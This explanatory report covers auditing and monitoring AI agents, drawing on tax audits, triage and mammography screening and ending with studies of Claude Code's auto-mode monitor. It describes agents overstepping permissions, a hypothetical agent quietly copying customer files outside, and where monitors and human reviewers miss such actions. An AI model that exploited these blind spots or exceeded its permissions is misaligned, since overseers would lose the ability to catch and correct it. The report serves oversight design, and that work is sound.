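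Harms that few people see are a more lasting problem. A threat to one person or a scam aimed at a few pensioners will never have many views. In 2020 Facebook product manager Ryan Barnes told reporters, according to VentureBeat, that the company expected to use more automation for less severe violations, especially if they weren't going viral. This is a sensible use of limited review time, but human reviewers are then less likely to see errors on such posts. Posts in languages with few speakers are doubly disadvantaged because they have fewer potential viewers and classifiers often have fewer examples to learn from.

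User reports can catch some quiet harms, but only after someone recognizes the harm, and scam victims may not do so until their money is gone. Better detection may help more than better ranking, since ranking can only order the cases that reach the queue. Meta (2026) announced that in early tests, one of its new AI systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. Meta doesn't say how many attempts the new system missed.

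## What can random audits find that targeted review cannot?

Random audits can find kinds of harm that a monitor doesn't flag and nobody suspects, and they can measure how common that harm is. This is quick for common failures but very slow for rare ones. Targeted review can't measure how common such harm is, because it produces no labels for the cases it leaves out (the problem of selective labels).

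In the worked example, the monitor's 1,000 top-ranked actions include 80 of the day's 100 harmful ones. To estimate how many harmful actions are among the 99,000 unflagged ones, reviewers can read a random sample of the unflagged actions. The share of harmful actions in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all 99,000.

### The rule of three

Most audits of this kind will find nothing, and the company then has to decide how reassuring that is. Suppose a share p of the unflagged actions is harmful. One randomly chosen action is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

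(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n random cases contain no harm, the rate of harm is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 90% confidence, the limit is about 2.3/n. The US housing department (HUD, 2011) gives auditors sample sizes for 90% confidence when they expect to find no errors. They need 48 items without errors to rule out an error rate of 5%, and 23 to rule out 10%. The 2.3/n formula gives sample sizes of 46 and 23.

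Suppose the company audits 100 of its 99,000 unflagged actions every day, or 3,000 in 30 days. The table shows what it could expect at different levels of hidden harm.

| Unflagged harmful actions per day | Expected finds in 30 days | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99 | 3 | 5% |
| 200 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 61 | practically zero |

If the monitor missed 2,000 harmful actions a day, the audits would probably find one on the first day. If it missed 20 a day, they would find one about every 50 days, and by then the agents would have taken about 1,000 harmful actions that nobody flagged.

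Even after a month of clean audits, the monitor could be missing many harmful actions. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean audits put the rate of harmful actions among unflagged ones below 0.1%, which still allows up to about 99 a day. The monitor could be flagging only 80 of 179 harmful actions a day, or 45%, while the company believes it flags nearly all of them. Ruling out 20 or more missed harmful actions a day would take almost 15,000 clean audits, or five months. If the true figure were 20 a day, estimating it to within 50% either way would take about 76,000 audits, or two years.

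The limit depends on how many actions people audit and hardly at all on how many there are. The US Government Accountability Office's manual *Statistical Sampling* calls it incorrect to think that a sample must be a certain percentage of the population. If a sample of 100 would be enough for an unlimited population, an auditor needs 91 items from a population of 1,000 and 99 from one of 10,000. A company with many agents can therefore limit the rate of harmful actions without auditing many more of them, but the number of harmful actions can still grow. If the company had ten times as many unflagged actions, 3,000 clean audits would still put the rate below 0.1%, but that would allow 990 harmful actions a day.

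The audits also have to be recent. If the company installed a new version of its agent a week ago, only 700 of the 3,000 audits cover that version, and the limit rises to 3/700, or about 0.43%. The new version could therefore be taking more than 400 harmful actions a day.

Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. In an example from the GAO manual, evaluators want to know how often a supply depot couldn't fill an order because the item was out of stock. They check a random sample of 100 of the 12,000 orders and find 36 such cases, which gives an estimate of 36% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. With a sample of 400, the margin falls to about 5 points.

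### How financial auditors sample

Financial auditors have long had to draw conclusions about records they can't read in full. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, has them use both sampling and what they already know. Auditors often know which accounts are likely to contain errors and plan their audits accordingly. Sampling is especially useful for accounts they have no special knowledge of. Auditors should examine an item individually when they can't justify the risk of leaving it out, for example because an error in it alone could exceed the total error they can tolerate. They can sample from the rest, but every remaining item should have a chance of being selected.

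Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect to find nothing wrong. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes auditors who inspect a sample from a large inventory for evidence that the whole inventory meets certain criteria. A single defective item often triggers further action. The auditor picks the highest acceptable defect rate and divides three by it to get the sample size for 95% confidence, a calculation known as the rule of three. To rule out a rate of 1%, the auditor needs to inspect about 300 items and find no defects.

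A company that oversees agents could treat its random audits the same way. Suppose an auditor finds that an agent uploaded customer files to outside storage. The company can't estimate the rate precisely from one case in 3,000, but its reviewers can now search the logs for every similar upload. That search is targeted review for a kind of harm that nobody had thought to target before the audit. *AS 2315* similarly says auditors who discover fraud should consider its implications more broadly than those of an ordinary error.

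Monetary-unit sampling gives each dollar, rather than each invoice, the same chance of selection. Suppose an auditor wants 50 selections from invoices totaling $1 million. They choose a random dollar among the first 20,000, then every 20,000th dollar after it, and examine the invoices those dollars belong to. A $200 invoice has a 1% chance of selection, a $2,000 invoice a 10% chance, and an invoice of $20,000 or more is certain to be examined. If all 50 selections are correct, then by the rule of three, overstatements probably make up less than about 6% of the total, or $60,000.

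For AI agents, the equivalent of dollars would be the damage an action could do, such as the number of customer records it can change. The method resembles risk-weighted flagging, but small items keep a known chance of selection. Its weakness is relying on the recorded size, so an invoice that should read $20,000 but reads $20 has only a 0.1% chance of selection. The same problem would arise if a company underestimated the damage an agent's action could do, so setting a minimum chance of selection for every action would be sensible.

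The PCAOB standard also warns that auditors looking for unrecorded purchases must sample from a source that would include them, such as later payments, rather than from the recorded purchases. Similarly, auditing an agent's log won't reveal actions that the log leaves out. The standard adds that auditors may fail to recognize an error in a document they have examined. If reviewers recognize only 60% of the harmful actions they read, 3,000 clean audits are consistent with up to 165 harmful actions a day instead of 99.

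### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

When every case has the same chance of selection, it is simple to project a total from the sample. If an auditor examines every twentieth item in an account and finds overstatements of $3,000, the projected total is $60,000, because each item examined represents 20 in the account.

Horvitz–Thompson weighting, or inverse-probability weighting, extends this to cases with unequal chances. A case that had probability p of selection counts 1/p times:

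estimated total harm = sum of (harm found in a case / its chance of selection)

The estimate is right on average because a case with a 1% chance of being selected for review appears in about one sample out of 100, and counts as 100 cases when it does.

Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 actions a high score and 9,000 a low score. Reviewers read half of the high-scoring actions and 1% of the low-scoring ones.

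| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Chance of review | 50% | 1% |
| Actions reviewed | 500 | 90 |
| Harmful actions found | 40 | 1 |
| Weight of each find | 2 | 100 |
| Estimated harmful actions | 80 | 100 |

Of the 590 reviewed actions, 41 are harmful, an unweighted rate of 6.9%. The weighted estimate is 180 out of 10,000, or 1.8%. The unweighted rate is almost four times too high because reviewers concentrated on actions that looked dangerous.

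With this correction, a few cases can dominate the result. One more find among the low-scoring actions would have raised the estimate to 280, and one fewer would have lowered it to 80. Weighting also can't account for actions that had no chance of review, since they never appear in any sample.

### The US tax experiment

The US tax agency, the IRS, uses both random and targeted audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency to find out whether one policy could serve the purposes of both. In the period they studied, the IRS selected about 15,000 tax returns a year, at random within groups based on income and tax credits, for research audits that check nearly every line. It used these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. Separate operational audits targeted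 returns that looked likely to understate the tax due, and usually examined only specific issues.

The IRS used the random audits, not the operational ones, to build the scoring formula that helps select returns for operational audits. So part of the operational audits' success came from the random audits.

The researchers' method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, replaces the two programs with a single draw:

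1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency can reserve some places for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. A formula turns the predictions into weights. One setting controls how strongly the weights favor high predictions.
4. The method groups returns with similar weights into bins.
5. For each remaining place, it draws a bin, with better chances for bins with a higher average weight, and then draws a return from that bin at random.
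6. After the audits, the agency estimates the tax gap by inverse-probability weighting and retrains the model.

A further option sets a minimum chance for every bin, so that a single find in a neglected bin doesn't get an enormous weight.

To test the method, Henderson and colleagues treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, so they knew the right answer for every return, including those a policy didn't select. Each policy chose 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000 and received the results a year late. The choices in the first two years were random, and the researchers repeated the test on 20 overlapping subsets of the data.

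In the table, bias is how far the estimate of average underpayment was from the truth across the repetitions, and spread is its standard deviation across them. A "no-change" audit is one that found less than $200.

| Policy | Revenue found | Bias | Spread | No-change audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
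| Highest predictions plus a random share, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random share only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the tax returns with the highest predictions found more than three times as much revenue as auditing at random, but gave a badly biased estimate of the tax gap. Adaptive Bin Sampling found nearly as much revenue and removed almost all of the bias. The differences in revenue between the five policies that used predictions were within the margin of error.

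However, the new method's estimates varied a lot. Combining bias and spread (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of about 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and about 10% for the model-based estimate with a random share. The model-based estimate, though biased, would have been the better choice if the only goal were to be close to the truth in a typical year.

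Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. An agency can calculate how much an unbiased estimate is likely to vary, and can reduce that variation by auditing more, but it can't calculate a model's bias without a random sample for comparison. The researchers could measure the bias in this test only because they already had the answers. A company that wants a rough internal figure might reasonably choose the model-based estimate, as long as it keeps checking that estimate against the random share.

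The policy with no deliberate exploration found the most revenue, which counts against random audits. Ignoring returns that its model rated as safe didn't seem to hurt it. The researchers suggest that the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns led the policy to audit varied cases anyway, but warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. The model also started with two years of random audits. A company that had only reviewed its monitor's top alerts would not have that data.

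### What has happened to the IRS program?

The IRS has cut its research audits sharply since the years in the experiment. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the approximate numbers.

| Tax year | Research audits |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 per year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 per year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS attributed the reduction in its sample to declining resources. Since tax year 2019, it has used AI models to help choose the sample. Of the 4,000 returns for 2021, 1,500 came from a random draw in which every return had a chance of being selected. The draw used groups designed to pick up new types of underpayment. The other 2,500 were returns whose filers were likely to owe a lot more tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the estimate of the tax gap more uncertain despite the better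 targeting. The old sample included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed one major credit for low-income workers, and the new one has included fewer than 500. With a fifth as many returns, the margin of error for that group more than doubles.

Even a large random sample would miss some underpayment, because examiners don't find everything. The IRS applies a statistical correction for this, which raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax for 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the estimate is tax that examiners didn't find. GAO noted in a later update to *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS was working on a new way to estimate undetected underpayment but had paused work on a process for validating its AI sampling models.

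The research program appears to have survived, but its main public result is overdue. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, writes that the program, which Johnson started at the IRS, is still in force. The latest projection of the tax gap is $696 billion for 2022. The IRS published it in October 2024, and it draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The next update was due in fall 2025. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reported in mid-November that it was still missing. (The $606 billion is what remains after late payments and enforcement.)

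Bell's *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration had held up publication of the latest tax gap estimate, which could hide the cost of a steep fall in the agency's ability to audit the rich. The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". The missing update covers 2023, before the staff cuts, so it would provide a baseline for measuring their effect. An audit program that can embarrass the people who run it needs some protection from them. To protect its own audits, a company could commit in advance to a date for publishing the results.

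### The case against random audits

Most random audits examine someone who has done nothing wrong. In the tax experiment, 53% of them led to no meaningful change, compared with about 37% of audits of taxpayers with the highest predictions. A line-by-line examination burdens honest taxpayers and, according to research cited by Henderson and colleagues, may make them less willing to comply afterwards. For AI systems, the main burden is usually the reviewer's time, but reading ordinary users' conversations without any reason for suspicion also intrudes on their privacy.

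The more damaging evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants, on the condition that the extra inspections be assigned at random. According to J-PAL, a research center that works on field experiments, each plant in this group had one guaranteed visit in the first quarter and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

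Plants given extra random inspections complied only slightly better than those in the comparison group. The random inspections also found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, the plants it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to build a model of the regulator's choices. From simulations with this model, they estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The small effect of the extra visits, by contrast, was measured directly in the experiment.

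This is strong evidence against using random review as the main way to stop harm, and the worked example supports the same conclusion. Judged only by the number of harmful actions caught, moving 100 of the company's 1,000 daily reviews from the bottom of the monitor's list to random audits is a very bad trade. The company would miss at most about eight harmful actions a day that it would otherwise have caught, assuming that the monitor ranks actions better than chance, while the audits would find one every 50 days.

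### Why a small random share is still worth having

But the company uses those 100 reviews to gather information. The Gujarat experiment measured how much extra visits reduced pollution, and did not test whether they helped the regulator estimate pollution or choose better targets. The regulator could have improved at both, since Duflo and colleagues also found that it had poor information about the plants and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

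The inspectors' judgment may also be a poor guide to how well a monitor can target. A factory can't easily change its equipment overnight, so last year's worst polluter is a reasonable place to look this year. AI agents change much more often, so past results are a weaker guide to where they will fail next. (Random audits may also deter people from exploiting a policy's gaps, which is a separate benefit.)

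Choosing auditors at random can also help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) describes another experiment in Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Reporting improved and pollution fell. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. But the results suggest that a developer shouldn't choose and pay the people who audit its own AI system.

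Random audits can also sample riskier cases more often. Suppose 9,000 of the 99,000 unflagged actions could do serious damage, and 15 of the 20 harmful ones are among them. If the company spends 80 of its 100 daily audits on that group and 20 on the remaining 90,000, it will find a harmful action about every seven days instead of every 50. Weighting each audited action by the inverse of its probability of selection still gives an unbiased estimate of how many of the 99,000 are harmful.

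If the company has misjudged which actions are dangerous, and all 20 harmful ones are in the larger group, the same plan will find one only every 225 days. That is much worse than plain random choice, but far better than never auditing the larger group.

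## What do emergency departments and cancer screening show?

Emergency departments and cancer screening show that sorting cases by risk can save experts a lot of time without obvious harm, as long as someone still looks at every case. They also show how many serious cases a triage system can misjudge. Hospitals can count these mistakes because many of the patients get visibly worse later, but companies that oversee AI agents often have no equivalent signal.

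### How the Emergency Severity Index works

Most US emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. In the current version, which the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) explains, a nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need immediate life-saving treatment? Someone who has stopped breathing or has a severe allergic reaction is level 1.
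2. Would it be unsafe for the patient to wait? Patients who may soon deteriorate, are newly confused, or are in severe pain or distress are level 2.
3. How many types of resources will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
4. Are the patient's vital signs worrying? If an adult has a pulse above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has blood oxygen below 92%, the nurse reconsiders whether the level should be more urgent.

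Three different blood tests count as one resource, but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Someone with a sprained ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4, and someone who needs only a prescription refill is level 5.

The first two questions are about expected harm, as in risk-weighted flagging. The third is about workload. Some hospitals use the answer to send simple cases to a separate area, so they don't wait behind complicated ones.

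If a patient gets worse before a doctor sees them, the nurse can amend the triage level and record what changed and how the nurse responded. Colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to downgrade patients when beds or staff are short, but the Emergency Nurses Association warns against this. It wants the level to reflect only the patient's risk, even if a level 2 patient then has to wait.

AI oversight also needs to keep risk scores separate from reviewer capacity. BACID, the queue rule for content moderation, admits fewer posts for review when the queue is long, but it doesn't lower its estimate of how harmful they are. If reviewers lowered the scores on busy days, the company's records would make those days look safer than they were.

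### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. In AI oversight, these correspond to missed harm and false alarms.

Trauma systems, which decide whether an injured person should go to a specialized trauma center, accept a lot of overtriage to limit undertriage. The American College of Surgeons has long advised them to keep undertriage at or below about 5% and has treated overtriage of roughly 25–35% as acceptable.

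The targets are set this way because undertriage does more harm than overtriage. If it does ten times as much harm, it makes sense to send a patient to the trauma center whenever the chance of severe injury is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Among patients right at this cut-off, ten out of eleven will not have needed the trauma center.

Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, argue that overtriage can be as harmful as undertriage because it takes time and resources away from the patients who need them most. Turan described the same problem for guards that escalate too many routine actions.

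### What 5.3 million visits revealed

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' ratings with the care patients later received. It used the records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California from 2016 to 2020.

A group of emergency physicians and nurses first wrote rules for what counted as an error. For example, a level 3 patient who later needed a breathing tube counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. Clinicians checked 200 records without seeing how the rules had classified them, and agreed with the rules 96% of the time.

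By these rules, nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits. The researchers also counted the more serious errors separately, such as assigning level 3 to a patient who needed critical treatment or level 2 to a patient who needed no resources.

| | All errors, share of visits | More serious errors, share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Overtriage | 28.9% | 7.0% |
| Undertriage | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The undertriage rate of 3.3% is a share of all visits, and most patients are not critically ill, so the rate can be below the trauma target even when nurses undertriage many of the patients who are. Among patients who needed critical treatment, nurses assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2 (the sensitivity) and the other third to level 3, 4 or 5.

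The overtriage figure probably exaggerates how badly nurses did, because the rules used information that nobody had when the patient arrived. It can be right to see a patient with chest pain quickly even if they turn out to need very little.

Sax and colleagues found that the risk of undertriage was about 18% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 41% higher for Black men than for White women, after adjusting for age, vital signs and other factors. Patients who were young, male or from poorer neighborhoods had a higher risk of both undertriage and overtriage.

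The study may understate some of these gaps because it measured urgency largely by the treatment patients received. If doctors also undertreated a group, some of the triage errors for that group would not be counted.

The standard of comparison also matters. Hinson and colleagues studied 96,071 visits to a Brazilian hospital where doctors entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing how it had turned out. By that standard, nurses misjudged 17% of visits and were more likely to undertriage older patients. In the California study, however, the oldest patients had the lowest risk of undertriage. The studies differ in both patients and standards, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

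Sax and colleagues also used what happened to patients later to find a specific weakness in triage. In about 12,000 visits, a level 3 patient needed concentrated sugar solution, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or another diabetes drug that lowers blood sugar. The researchers suggest flagging such drugs at triage, which would be much easier than improving nurses' judgment in general.

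All of these results are for version 4 of the ESI. Version 5 has clearer instructions and a new section on bias, but Sax and colleagues had no data on whether it works better.

### Does AI improve emergency triage?

Early results from AI-supported triage are promising but uneven. The medical website iatroX describes a study at three sites where staff identified 83.1% of critical-care patients after adopting AI support, up from 78.8% before. The median time from arrival to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. Other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement.

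*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger effect. The study randomized 18,000 patients among an AI-supported system, the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, another widely used scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with Manchester. That benefit is surprisingly large for a change in how staff sort patients, and the study has a single author and covers one department, so other hospitals should try to reproduce the result before relying on it.

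AI may also do better without human input on some narrow predictions. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, a model identified 70.8% of the patients whom hospitals later admitted, while triage nurses identified 64.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't improve the result. But admission is only a rough guide to urgency, and the review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* warns that few such systems have been thoroughly tested outside the hospitals that developed them.

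### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI-assisted triage comes from breast cancer screening. In most European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could identify which scans needed only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomized 105,934 women at four sites in Sweden to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers.

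In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 to 10. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but they looked at the marks only after reading the scan without them.

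Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported workload and detection in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

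| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false positives. The trial didn't measure how long each reading took, so the reduction in hours could be larger or smaller than 44.2%.

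The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, a test of non-inferiority. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, just under the 20% limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 82 cases against 93 could easily be due to chance.

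Most of the AI group's gain in sensitivity came from finding cancers that would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

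Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some of them might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers in the AI group were small invasive ones, and the group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, than the comparison group. Longer follow-up would show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds.

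### Was it the triage that helped?

The triage probably explains the savings in work, but it can't directly explain the extra cancers detected. Two radiologists read the highest-risk scans in both groups, and triage only removed a reader from lower-scoring scans. The extra detections most likely came from the marks on the scans and radiologists' knowledge of the scores. A lighter workload may also have left the radiologists more alert.

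Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the scores to influence radiologists, whom they expected to be more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. They also warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI. To isolate the effect of triage, a trial would need another group in which the AI chose how many radiologists read each scan but showed them neither scores nor marks.

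MASAI also doesn't show that people can safely stop reading low-risk scans. An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, makes this look tempting:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found at screening | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Skipping every scan with a score of 1 to 7 would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed only six of the 244 cancers found. But those scans may have contained more than six cancers, because a single radiologist read each one knowing that its score was low, and people tend to miss very rare targets.

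In earlier studies of the same AI system, according to Lång and colleagues, 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The AI looks much better when the test includes only cancers that people found at the time, which is the problem of selective labels. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since some interval cancers were not yet visible on the scan.

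Some evidence supports giving AI a larger role. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists reading the same scans. MASAI tested a more cautious change, from two readers to one. A company that reviews 1,000 of its agents' 100,000 daily actions has no human reader for the other 99,000, and MASAI provides no evidence for going that far.

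### What carries over to AI oversight?

The easiest idea to borrow is to give riskier cases more review. The company in the worked example could have one person read 900 actions a day and a second person reread the top 100, which still takes 1,000 reviews. Suppose the top 100 include 30 harmful actions, and each reviewer recognizes 60% of the harmful actions they see. The first reviewer would miss 12, and the second would catch about seven of those if their mistakes were independent. If two of the 100 actions that the company no longer reviews are harmful, it would miss about one that it would have caught before.

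Nurses also reassess waiting patients and move them up the queue if they get worse. A monitor can do the same for an agent's session by rescoring all of it after each step, because the first ten commands may look harmless until the eleventh reveals what they were for.

Companies can also add a second rating, as the Brazilian hospital did. After an incident, a reviewer with full knowledge of what happened could rate the agent's action again and compare the new rating with the monitor's original score. Over time, these comparisons might reveal a pattern like the one with diabetes drugs.

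This works only for harm that is eventually discovered. Tumors grow until patients or doctors notice them, and the MASAI trial could link women's screening results to a cancer registry. It still needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to count 175 interval cancers. A company would probably replace its AI agent several times in two years.

Patients also don't usually try to defeat triage. Some may exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner, but this mostly leads to overtriage. Someone who uses an agent to steal data wants its actions to get a low score, and can keep changing the method until they do. A monitor's record on past cases is therefore less reliable evidence of future performance than Transpara's, since tumors don't change their appearance when a hospital moves its cut-off.

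Some harms from agents become apparent later. Staff will probably notice a deleted database within hours. But if an agent copies customer files to outside storage, the originals stay in place, so nobody may ever find out. To detect such misses, a company has to rely on random audits or planted test cases, and the test cases cover only the harms that someone thought to plant.

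## How well do people review the cases they are sent?

People miss many of the harmful cases they are sent, especially when those cases are rare, requests look routine and nothing on the screen signals a problem. In one test, 1,053 people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In a smaller study, people with more time and a clearer task did better but still missed most of the hidden errors.

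### The Claude Code study

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a monitor makes most of these decisions instead. Actions that only read files and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check. The monitor checks everything else, using the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something dangerous. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

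Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared the monitor with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it had no effect.) Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

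| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the monitor stopped 89%. If either could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding a human check of every request to the monitor would have stopped only 0.6 percentage points more.

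People also did worse on the commands that the monitor missed, where their review mattered most. They stopped 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked. If people's mistakes had been independent of the monitor's, they would have stopped about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Habit or fatigue would explain the fall, but testers who click through quickly may reach 50 requests sooner, so part of the fall could come from differences between testers.

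In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 1% of requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how they review. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, but they have to read it to do so. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

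The study has several limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may read more carefully when their own database is in danger. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in interrupting users less. It also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor blocked in this test. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%, though indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain this monitor's score, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

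A gap of 75 percentage points is probably too large for these limits to reverse, at least for plainly dangerous commands. The 13.6% figure is less useful as a general estimate of reviewers' catch rate, because it describes people clicking through routine requests in the middle of another task.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

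By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the study if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully.

### When danger depends on permission

The monitor did much worse when the danger of an action depended on what the user had meant to allow. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left open what the agent could touch, then compared 253 of its actions with an answer key. The monitor missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

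One reason was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the monitor. Among the 160 actions the monitor checked, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Anthropic earlier reported a miss rate of 17%, based on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't regard the results as contradictory.

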